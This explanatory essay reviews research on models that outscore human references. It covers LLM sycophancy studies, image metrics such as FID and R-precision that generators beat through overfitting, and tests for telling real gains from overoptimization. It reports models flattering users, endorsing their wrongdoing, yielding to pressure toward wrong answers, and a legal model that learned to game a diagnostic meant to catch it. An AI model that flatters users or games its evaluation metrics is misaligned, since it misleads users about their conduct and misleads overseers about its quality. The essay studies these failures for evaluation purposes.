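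By this measure, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The abstract of the *Science* paper gives the models' lead as "49% more often than humans", and its main text puts the lead on this dataset at 48%. The paper's chart shows that these are percentage points, since it labels each model's bar with its difference from the 39% baseline. A relative increase of 49% would raise the rate to only 58%. The counts in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) confirm this, giving the models an average of 87%, more than twice the human rate.

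The same counts show where the gap comes from:

| Replies from | Explicit endorsement | Explicit disapproval | Neither | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.3% | 19.2% | 68.5% | 39.1% |
| Average of 11 models | 25.0% | 3.2% | 71.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 39.3% | 3.9% | 56.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.3% | 5.0% | 76.7% | 78.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.0% | 3.2% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

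Most replies took no explicit position. As a share of all replies, the models endorsed the action twice as often as people and disapproved a sixth as often. Mistral-7B endorsed slightly less often than people, and its high agreement rate comes entirely from how rarely it objected. Much of the overshoot therefore comes from the models criticizing less often than people, which a developer who counted only praise would overlook.

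The second dataset has 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. The top human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

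The third dataset has 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models' average endorsement rate was 47%, with no human figure for comparison. The models differed from each other far more on these statements than on ordinary advice. Gemini's rate fell from 80% on the advice questions to 25%, while DeepSeek's fell from 94% to 71%.

### Which people to compare with

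The 39% baseline comes mostly from Reddit, where the researchers used the top-rated reply to each post. Professional columnists wrote the replies to only 39 of the 3,027 questions. Picking the top-rated reply is best-of-n selection scored by readers' votes, so if readers reward bluntness, the chosen reply will be harsher than a typical one. The people replying were also strangers to the asker. A friend might be gentler, knowing the asker and wanting to keep the friendship. As a hypothetical example, if friends endorsed 80% of these actions, the models' lead would shrink from 48 percentage points to 7.

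Even so, a chatbot that agreed as often as a friend would not necessarily give good advice. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 people what support they would want with a personal problem, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. People valued understanding and validation much more from someone close, but valued practical advice about equally from both. They may want a chatbot to respond more like a stranger giving a frank opinion. Cheng and colleagues say in the preprint that they aimed to describe how common endorsement is, not to define ideal behavior, which varies between people and cultures.

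For the disputes, the human baseline is 0% only because the researchers selected posts where the community had condemned the poster. A second group of people would have cleared some of those posters, and how often they would do so is the fair baseline, just as a second human writer is the fair comparison for word overlap. Cheng and colleagues report that their finding holds with other baselines, including the judgments of paid online workers.

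Another way to check whether a model agrees too readily is to give it the same dispute from each side, which requires no human baseline. Naveed and Fain (2026) did this with GPT-5.4-mini on 1,591 disputes in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. The model told both narrators they were not in the wrong in 24.6% of cases. Sometimes nobody is to blame, but a model that often clears both sides is giving verdicts that depend on who asks.

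### Better ratings and fewer apologies

Counting endorsements cannot show whether they do harm, so Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the Reddit community had blamed the narrator. They read either an answer that took their side or one that said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing answers, in points on seven-point scales:

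| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the agreeing answers more. The effect on their judgment of the dispute was the same whether the tone was warm or neutral, and whether or not they were told that a person had written the answer, although they rated answers more highly when told this. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the agreeing one, possibly because the agreeing answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

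A developer who used these quality ratings as a target metric would therefore have favored the answers that made people less willing to make amends. The imagined disputes are a fair example of people approving of answers that work against their interests, because outsiders had judged the narrator to be at fault. The real conflicts are less clear, because nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not what they later did.

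The experiments compared agreeing answers with critical ones, so they do not show how agreement compares with a balanced answer. Part of the difference may have arisen because the critical answers made people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues found a neutral condition hard to create because participants often took neutral answers as implicit approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral assistant, which presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the effects they found were smaller. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who talked to an agreeing assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to the neutral one. The agreeing group spent just as much time with other people as the neutral group. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeing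 assistant did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Still, when 500 participants tried an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging assistant without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one.

### How much agreement people want

Recent studies suggest that more agreement wins more approval only up to a point. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, pointed out that research on sycophancy did not examine whether people perceive it. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people rate answers to work and personal conflicts. The answers came in five levels: critical, neutral, mildly supportive, strongly approving and gushing.

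Participants generally noticed the increase in flattery. Their trust in the assistant and their view of its competence peaked at the neutral or mildly supportive level, then fell as the answers became more flattering. Warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for the gushing answers. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared only two levels and so could not have seen a peak between them. Agreement is therefore another feature with a best value in the middle, even when the measure is approval, though the level people trust most does not necessarily produce the best advice.

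Naveed and Fain tested that difference by giving GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, two told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the last left its ordinary behavior unchanged. All four versions did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. They then measured accuracy on questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. In a separate test, 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it out of 5.

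| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

The most accurate version had the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and people trusted it less too. The two sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable. On one set of questions with two possible answers, the ordinary version chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

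The lower ratings don't prove that people dislike accuracy. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, and people may have objected to the tone. The study also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so no participant chose between a true answer and a pleasant false one. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the four versions of the assistant. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

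Yu and Rau also compared ten recent models on 20 real conflicts, using the models themselves as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the least sycophantic answers. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were the most sycophantic, each averaging above 4.3 on a seven-point scale. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 fell in between. Most models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about work conflicts. The comparison included no human replies, so it does not show which models still agree more than people do.

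## Generated images that score better than real photographs

Researchers can disagree about whose answers make a fair baseline for a chat assistant. The standard for realism in images is simpler, because a generated image can't look more like a photograph than a real one does. If a generator scores higher than real photographs on a measure of realism, the most likely explanation is that the measure doesn't capture some part of realism.

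Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers train a generator on most of the photographs and hold out 50,000 for validation. They then generate 50,000 images, spread evenly over the classes, and calculate FID for both the generated images and the held-out photographs.

### Why real photographs do not score zero

The Inception-v3 classifier converts each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. For the real set r and the generated set g, researchers calculate the average of each feature, μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Then

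$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term adds the squared differences between the averages. The second compares the spreads and is zero if the covariance matrices are identical. (Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature averages 2.0 in photographs and 2.5 in generated images, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.6, the distance is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

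On ImageNet, FID's statistics for real images come from the training photographs. Sampling error explains some of the validation photographs' score of 1.68. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared pairs of real samples from CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. FID was 24.3 with 2,000 photographs in each sample and 1.99 with 25,000. Making the samples 12.5 times as large reduced FID about twelvefold, as expected if nearly all of it was sampling error. ImageNet's training and validation photographs may also differ slightly in content, which would raise the score regardless of sample size.

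### Training directly on the distance

For years developers used FID only to compare finished models, but they kept the designs that lowered it, so they were already optimizing for it. By 2026 several generators had scored below 1.68, the FID of real photographs, including BAR-L at 1.01.

Yang and colleagues used the distance itself as the training objective. The difficulty is that a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, while one training step can handle about a thousand. When they calculated the distance from each batch of 1,024 images alone, the FID of a small generator called pMF-B got worse, rising from 3.31 to 3.84. They solved this by keeping running averages across batches:

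$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \beta\,\mu_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

With β set to 0.999, the running averages mostly reflect the last thousand or so batches. The covariances are tracked in a similar way. Each step uses the running averages to calculate the distance but adjusts the generator only through the images in the current batch. This lowered pMF-B's FID to 0.81. With longer training, the largest versions of three generators all reached 0.72.

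The method also let JiT-L generate images in one step instead of its usual 50. Before this training, the model produced almost nothing recognizable in one step, with an FID of 292. After training on the distance in several feature spaces, it produced sensible images, with an FID of 0.85.

A score of 0.72 is hard to explain, because the 50,000 generated images are also a random sample with their own sampling error. If that error is about as large as it is for photographs, more than half of the validation set's 1.68 must come from a real difference between the training and validation photographs. In that case, a model that perfectly imitated the training photographs would score better than the validation set without exploiting any flaw in the metric. Alternatively, the features of generated images may vary less than those of photographs, which would make the statistics of a sample less noisy.

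### Six feature spaces instead of one

Yang and colleagues suspected that Inception-v3, an old classifier, was missing visible faults. They therefore repeated the calculation with the features of five newer networks: ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Raw distances are on very different scales (validation photographs score 56.87 with ConvNeXt and 0.04 with MAE), so they divided each distance by the one for real validation photographs:

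$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{distance from generated images to training photographs}}{\text{distance from validation photographs to training photographs}}$$

Real validation photographs score 1.00 by definition. The distance is built from squared differences, so a ratio of 4 means the differences are roughly twice as large as those for the validation photographs.

They then trained copies of pMF-B, each to reduce the distance in one feature space, and measured the results in all six. None of the copies in this table was trained on CLIP.

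| Training objective | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
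| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

In each of the first five columns, the copy trained in that space has the best result. Training on Inception features cut the Inception ratio by about three-quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Training on SigLIP2 more than halved the CLIP ratio but raised FID from 3.31 to 7.71. A developer who looked only at FID would have rejected the SigLIP2 model, although Yang and colleagues found that the models trained on newer networks generated objects with better structure.

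Training on FID alone improved the average of the six ratios from 6.87 to 4.86 for pMF-H, the largest model in the same family, and made its images more varied. *Recall*, the share of real photographs that have a generated image close by in feature space, rose from 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for validation photographs. For JiT-H, however, FID improved from 1.97 to 0.72 while the average ratio worsened from 7.66 to 10.18. The model had also gone from 50 steps to one, which may have caused some of the worsening.

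The best 256-pixel model in the main comparison was a pMF-H trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together. Its average ratio was 1.89 and its FID was 0.77. The average conceals a wide range:

| Feature space | Part of the training objective | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | Yes | 0.35 |
| Inception | Yes | 0.46 |
| SigLIP2 | Yes | 2.46 |
| ConvNeXt | No | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | No | 1.74 |
| CLIP | No | 5.77 |

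The ratio averages 1.09 across the three spaces used in training and 2.69 across the other three. Averaging also lets a very low ratio in one space offset a high one in another, even though a ratio below 1 doesn't indicate extra realism. If every ratio below 1 counted as 1, the model's average would be 2.16.

### The human comparison

Yang and colleagues call the six-space ratio a more robust automatic metric than FID, but they did not want it to replace human judgment. They showed people two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and asked which looked more faithful, with ties allowed. Some trials compared a generator's images from before and after training on the distance, and others compared a generator's images with real validation photographs. In total, seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes.

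People preferred the trained version of each of the three generators to the original. The strongest generator, the pMF-H with the average ratio of 1.89, did better against photographs than the others, but people still preferred the photographs. So the training improved the images, but the FID still ranked them incorrectly against photographs. Only seventeen people voted, though the result agrees with the distances in the newer feature spaces.

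### Inception Score

An older metric, the *Inception Score*, is even easier to push past the photographs. The classifier gives each image x a probability p(y|x) of belonging to each class y, and p(y) is the average of those probabilities over all the images. The score is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

The Inception Score is high when an image classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. With 1,000 classes the maximum is 1,000, and a generator could reach it by repeatedly producing one unmistakable image of each class.

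The formula for Inception Score doesn't use real photographs. ImageNet validation photographs score 232, because the classifier has low confidence on many of them. Every generator in the main comparison by Yang and colleagues scored higher. In a stress test, they deliberately overoptimized pMF-B on Inception-based scores, with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. Its Inception Score rose from 255 to 660 and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but its average ratio over the six spaces worsened from 13.70 to 50.66, and the images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts. In other early experiments, they repeatedly saw models with Inception Scores of 500 to 900 and FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 whose images looked poor. Some of those models must therefore have scored better than real photographs on both metrics.

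### Visual noise with a better FID than photographs

Chen went further and used no generator. Starting from random noise, Chen adjusted the pixels of 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features came close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The finished images are still unrecognizable noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of 512 real photographs. Both scores are far above 1.68 because the sets are so small, so they can only be compared with each other. The same procedure on CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real photographs.

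Generated images can score better than real photographs on FID because it depends only on means and covariances, which very different distributions can share. For example, a feature that is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and never anything else, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. So does a feature that follows the standard normal distribution. The FID between them is zero, even though the first is never near 0 and the second usually is.

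Chen proves that for every distribution with any spread, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. The normal distribution with that mean and covariance is an example unless the original is itself normal, in which case a suitably scaled set of random plus and minus signs works. In one demonstration, an artificial set of feature vectors in two clusters, adjusted to have the right mean and covariance, got an FID of 0.003. Held-out real features scored worse, at 19.5, with the same sample size.

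The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a common alternative to FID, did not distinguish the noise from real photographs either. KID compares averages of products of up to three features, and it was near zero for both.

Chen's own proposal, ZID, looks at how similar individual images are to one another. It works in four steps:

1. It pools the real and generated images and measures the similarity of every pair in feature space. It does this in three ways, one based on ranks, one sensitive to broad differences and one sensitive to very close neighbours.
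2. For each way, it adds up the similarities among the real images and, separately, among the generated images.
3. It compares these two totals with what random relabelling of the images as "real" or "generated" would produce. One comparison picks up shifts in both totals together, and another picks up a difference between them. That makes six comparisons in all.
4. It combines the six results so that one strong discrepancy is enough for a high score.

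The noise scored 17.2 and the held-out photographs scored 0.86. None of 499 random relabellings gave a score as high as 17.2. Chen does not treat this as a formal significance test, because the noise had been fitted to the same photographs the test used.

ZID can also show whether generated images are more alike than photographs are, which FID cannot. Chen shrank real features 10% towards their average, which made them less varied. The shrunken set had a very slightly better FID than the untouched one, at 19.43 against 19.50. In another experiment, Chen varied an image generator's *guidance*, a setting that makes images fit their class more strongly but reduces their variety. For the generator, DiT-XL/2, both FID and the ZID score were best at a guidance of 2. But ZID's separate measure of spread indicated that even at that setting the images were too alike in all six classes tested.

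ZID still depends on a network's features. If a generator matched the whole distribution of those features, ZID would measure no difference, whatever the images looked like. The noise images show that pictures can look very different from photographs even when their Inception features have nearly the same statistics.

### Copying the training photographs

A generator can also score better than new photographs by reproducing the ones it was trained on. If it returned training photographs at random, its output would differ from the training set only by sampling error, so it should do at least as well on FID as the validation photographs, without creating anything. On a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, a generator that returned each of them once would have an FID of exactly zero.

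Measuring the distance to the validation photographs instead removes this advantage, but it doesn't reveal the copying, because copied photographs have the statistics of real photographs. To look for copies, a developer can measure the distance from each generated image to the closest training photograph, and do the same for each validation photograph. If the generated images are consistently closer, the generator is probably copying its training photographs.

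The gains that Yang and colleagues reported are unlikely to have come from copying photographs, because their extra training used only precomputed means and covariances of the real features. Their generators had originally been trained on photographs, however, so checking for copies would still be worthwhile. That check would not detect the fault in Chen's noise images, which fit the statistics of one particular set of photographs without copying any of them.

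### Matching a caption

A text-to-image generator has to produce images that look real and fit their descriptions. Around 2020, the usual measure of fit was *R-precision*. Researchers generate an image from a caption, then mix that caption with 99 others chosen at random. One network, the image encoder, converts the image into a vector, and another, the text encoder, does the same for each caption. The image passes if its own caption's vector is the most similar to the image's. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

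*Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter, 2019) reports an R-precision of 68.6% for real photographs from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with captions written by people. Images from the generator AttnGAN scored 83.8%, and those from its successor, DM-GAN, scored 91.9%, although neither generator could produce a convincing scene with several objects.

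Training AttnGAN involved first training a pair of encoders, then rewarding the generator for images whose vectors were similar to their captions' vectors. Many later generators were trained with the same encoders, which researchers then used again to calculate R-precision. Hinz and colleagues thought this reuse was one likely reason for the high scores. They noticed that generators often filled the background with a colour that suited a word in the caption, such as white for "snow", blue for "surf" or green for "grass". A real photograph may show less of that colour because, for example, a skier covers much of the snow.

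Generated images might also score higher because they really are easier to match to the captions. People wrote the captions to describe the photographs, but a photograph always contains things its caption leaves out, while a generated image can show mainly what the caption mentions. If that were the whole explanation, the generated images should still outscore the photographs when both are scored with someone else's encoders.

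In *TISE*, Dinh, Nguyen and Hua (2021) made that comparison using CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They also asked 40 people to rate images from 50 captions for naturalness and fit to the caption. The human scores below are percentages of the maximum rating.

| Source of images | R-precision, AttnGAN's encoders | R-precision, CLIP | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackGAN | 72.0 | 38.5 | 28.5 |
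| AttnGAN | 83.8 | 50.9 | 37.4 |
| DM-GAN | 92.2 | 65.9 | 41.5 |
| CPGAN | 93.6 | 70.4 | 43.7 |
| AttnGAN++ | 96.4 | 73.4 | 45.0 |
| Real photographs | 67.4 | 83.7 | 99.8 |

With CLIP, the photographs moved from last place to first. Including them exposed the problem with the original encoders. The five generators come in the same order in every column, so a developer who compared only generators would have had no reason to suspect the encoders.

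StackGAN doesn't quite fit this account. It predates AttnGAN's encoders, so it presumably did not train on them, yet it still scored higher than the photographs. The encoders may also underrate photographs for other reasons, such as cluttered scenes. The StackGAN figures are uncertain, though, because Dinh and colleagues give its R-precision with CLIP as 9.1 elsewhere in their paper.

Zhang, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation*, also blamed the shared encoders. They switched to encoders trained on a separate collection of real images and captions, and found that R-precision then agreed better with human judgment. With these encoders, real photographs scored 69.4 and three earlier generators scored between 49.8 and 59.1, while the team's own generator, XMC-GAN, scored 71.0. People also ranked images from all four generators by how well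 they fit the caption, and put XMC-GAN's image first 74.1% of the time.

XMC-GAN still scored higher than real photographs on R-precision, even with independent encoders. It had not trained with those encoders, but it had trained on the same sort of task, matching each image to its own caption and not to others. Changing the encoders cannot remove an advantage that comes from training on the task. The photographs still scored better on FID and on a test of whether the right objects were present, and the human rankings did not include photographs. R-precision also did not fully match those rankings, since people placed a generator called OP-GAN second, far behind XMC-GAN, but it had the lowest R-precision of the four.

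### Object detectors and CLIP

Hinz and colleagues had proposed that test for objects, *semantic object accuracy*, to address the problems with R-precision. If a caption mentions a pizza, the test checks whether an object detector, YOLOv3, finds one in the image. On average across 80 kinds of object, the detector found the mentioned object in 75.0% of real photographs and in 35.9% of images from the best generator they tested. They pointed out that generators could not easily overfit to the metric, because the detector was not used to train them.

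That protection ended when the developers of CPGAN put the metric's detector, YOLOv3, into their generator. CPGAN scored 77.0%, higher than real photographs. When Dinh and colleagues repeated the test with a different detector, Mask R-CNN, the photographs scored 90.0% and CPGAN scored 82.3%.

CPGAN was still far ahead of the next-best generator, at 67.5%. Much of its advantage therefore carried over to a detector it had not trained with. Its objects may have been easier to recognize, or the two detectors may share a weakness. Hinz and colleagues found that YOLOv3 relies heavily on texture and would detect a zebra in a shapeless patch of black and white stripes. People rated CPGAN slightly lower than AttnGAN++, which scored much worse on both detectors.

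Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator from 2022, uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts, so CLIP too was no longer an independent judge of its images. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) evaluated version 1.4 with the metrics from *TISE*. Its R-precision with CLIP was 92.8, compared with 83.5 for real photographs, but people who checked whether its images followed the prompt accepted only 29.3% of them.

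The shared text encoder is a plausible cause, but Segalis and colleagues do not test it. Stable Diffusion learned to reconstruct images from CLIP's encoding of their captions, though it was not trained to raise CLIP's similarity score. Guidance may also have contributed, since it exaggerates whatever in an image fits the prompt. An image can also score well on the metric without fully matching its prompt. An image of a red bench and a red clock fails the prompt "a red bench and a yellow clock", but it would still match that prompt better than 99 captions about giraffes and kitchens.

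Segalis and colleagues then retrained the model on more accurate captions. The share of images that people accepted rose from 29.3% to 48.1%, while R-precision rose by only one point, to 93.8. (The version that people judged had more training than the version scored on R-precision.) In a control experiment with the original captions, people accepted a few more images, but R-precision fell slightly. Once the generator scored higher than the real photographs, R-precision was of little use for measuring further progress.

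### Learned preference scores

Developers of text-to-image generators now also train against *preference scores*, which come from reward models for images and carry the same risks of overoptimization as for text. Unlike with FID, a generator may legitimately score better than real photographs on preference, because people can prefer dramatic light and a tidy composition to an ordinary snapshot. A generator that does so may make more attractive pictures without making more realistic ones.

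The photographs' scores may be unreliable. PickScore, a preference model from 2023, was trained on people's choices between pairs of generated images. Its training data contained no photographs, so a low score for a photograph could reflect that gap as much as people's preferences.

Filtering the training data can also make a generator score higher than real photographs before any preference training. The later training of Stable Diffusion 1.4 used only images that a model of aesthetic quality scored at 5 or higher. Even a generator that only copied this selection perfectly would get higher scores from that model than unselected photographs from the web.

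The choice of reference images matters in a similar way when developers train a model to reduce its distance from those images. Yang and colleagues did this with two copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each with a different reference set. One set contained 3 million images from the web, mostly realistic photographs, and that copy leaned towards photographic realism. The other contained 60,000 stylized images made by OpenAI's GPT-4o. That copy took on their illustrated look, and a smaller distance meant a closer match to another generator's style.

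To find out what a high preference score means, a developer could use the same scorer to rate real photographs and generated images of the same captions, then ask people separately which picture they like better and which one they think is a photograph. If people tend to prefer the generated images but pick the real ones as photographs, the preference score may be accurate, but it should not be read as a measure of realism.

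## Tests that separate a real gain from an overfitted one

When a model outscores the human reference, a developer can run seven tests to find out whether true quality rose too. No single test is conclusive, and the tests that take fewer resources can show whether the more demanding ones are worth running.

### 1. Score fresh human data in the same way

The developer collects human texts or photographs not used in training and scores them the same way as the model's outputs, with the same prompts, length limits, cleaning steps and sample size. If the new human data score as high as the model, the original reference score was wrong and the model has no lead. If they match the original reference score, the model's lead on the metric is real, though it may still have achieved it by exploiting the metric.

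The spread of human scores can be used to estimate how large a lead could arise by chance. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1, the averages of two samples of 400 human texts will differ by less than 0.14 about 95% of the time, so a lead of 0.1 could easily be chance.

Some metrics compare whole sets of texts, and for those the baseline is the distance between two sets of human texts. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, counted 67 grammatical features in five kinds of writing and speech, including news and conversation. They measured distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

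$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \text{similarity within set 1} + \text{similarity within set 2} - 2 \times \text{similarity between the sets}$$

where each term is an average over pairs of texts. They repeatedly drew two non-overlapping human sets and used the range of distances between them as the baseline. All seven open models they tested fell outside it. Which model came closest depended on the kind of text and not on the model's size. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly scales each model's distance from human text by the typical difference between two consecutive passages of human writing.

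Fresh human text is hard to find. Recent text may contain AI-written passages, so Nieth and colleagues used only text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But text that old may be in a model's training data.

### 2. Rescore the outputs with a held-out metric

If the model's lead over human data almost disappears on a held-out metric, the model has probably just learned one scorer's mistakes, but probably not if the lead stays about as large. The held-out metric should be built from different data and a different underlying model, because reward models with a common origin tend to make the same mistakes.

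Checking a gain with a second reward model can overstate it if both reward models were built on the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy on the same preferences. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The researchers used one reward model to choose the best of n answers and scored its choices with the others. The others gave lower scores, and the drop was much larger for reward models built on a different pretrained copy.

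An evaluator can also miss overfitting if it was trained on the same preference data as the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their RLHF models with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM-2, a Google language model that was not trained on them. PaLM-2's judgments revealed more cases in which answers got worse as training went on.

A held-out metric can also miss a real improvement. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted errors in answers and had a language model revise them. The model fixed 95.6% of the errors when it was given a user's feedback and 86.3% when it was not, but automatic judges ranked the revisions made without feedback higher. A model can learn to score well even on a metric designed to catch cheating. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) learned to write longer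 answers with more citations and jargon while avoiding a definite conclusion, and it also learned to score well on the diagnostic built to expose this.

### 3. Compare outputs that match on length and similar features

Length, list formatting, copied wording and agreement with the user can all raise a score without raising quality. To check one of these features, the developer pairs each model output with a human text that has about the same amount of it, then recalculates the model's lead. Sorting outputs into length buckets, as Singhal and colleagues did, serves the same purpose. The feature does not explain a lead that remains after this check, but a lead that disappears came with the feature, which may still have been useful.

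The developer should report how many outputs could be matched. If people write 50 to 150 words and the model writes 140 to 400, the only pairs of similar length combine the longest human texts with the model's shortest, and neither group is typical. Matching on an aspect of quality, such as the number of correct facts, would hide the improvement the developer is looking for.

### 4. Vary the optimization pressure

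The developer saves versions of the model throughout training and has people compare each version's outputs with the human references, without knowing which is which. If people's preference for the model rises along with the target metric, training is still improving quality. If their preference levels off while the metric keeps rising, the later gains are probably overfitting. If their preference falls while the metric rises, the model is overoptimized, as in the gold-model experiments by Gao and colleagues.

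A version saved halfway through a training run may not be the best possible model at its KL divergence, so Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate model to near convergence for each strength of KL penalty.

KL divergence cannot show which of two optimization methods is riskier. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three methods: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompts. Which one exploits a faulty metric most depends partly on which answers the metric misjudges. Suppose the metric overrates an answer that the starting model gives once in 10,000 attempts. Best-of-16 selection will encounter that answer only about 0.16% of the time, but reinforcement learning can make it common once it finds it.

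### 5. Check the metric above the human range

A metric may match people's judgments of ordinary texts but not of texts that score higher than nearly all human ones. The developer can check this by taking a few hundred pairs of outputs that both score above, say, 95% of human texts and asking two people to choose the better output in each pair. If the metric agrees with one person about as often as the second person does, it still works in that range. If the two people often agree with each other but the metric matches their choices only about half the time, as it would by chance, further gains on it mean little. ROUGE failed in this way on summaries from the model that Stiennon and colleagues trained with human feedback.

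The comparison with a second person is essential because high-scoring outputs are often similar, which lowers agreement between two people as well as between a person and the metric. If the two people agree only half the time, the test cannot show whether the metric works.

The pairs must also be new. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted an automatic judge's prompt on 15 code directories until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the judge matched them only 51.9% of the time with the same prompt.

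### 6. Train a classifier to tell the two apart

In a *classifier two-sample test*, a developer trains a classifier to tell model outputs from human ones and measures its accuracy on examples it has not seen. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out five steps:

1. Label equal numbers of human examples 0 and model outputs 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
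3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If the two sources have the same distribution, the accuracy on n test examples is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy above 52.6% would occur by chance only 5% of the time. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the probability of detecting the difference at that 5% level is about

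$$\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n} - 0.82}{\sqrt{1/4 - \varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would reveal the difference 94% of the time with 1,000 test examples, but only 26% of the time with 100. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this low power as a weakness of the method, along with the need to set aside data for training, which makes it a poor choice for small datasets.

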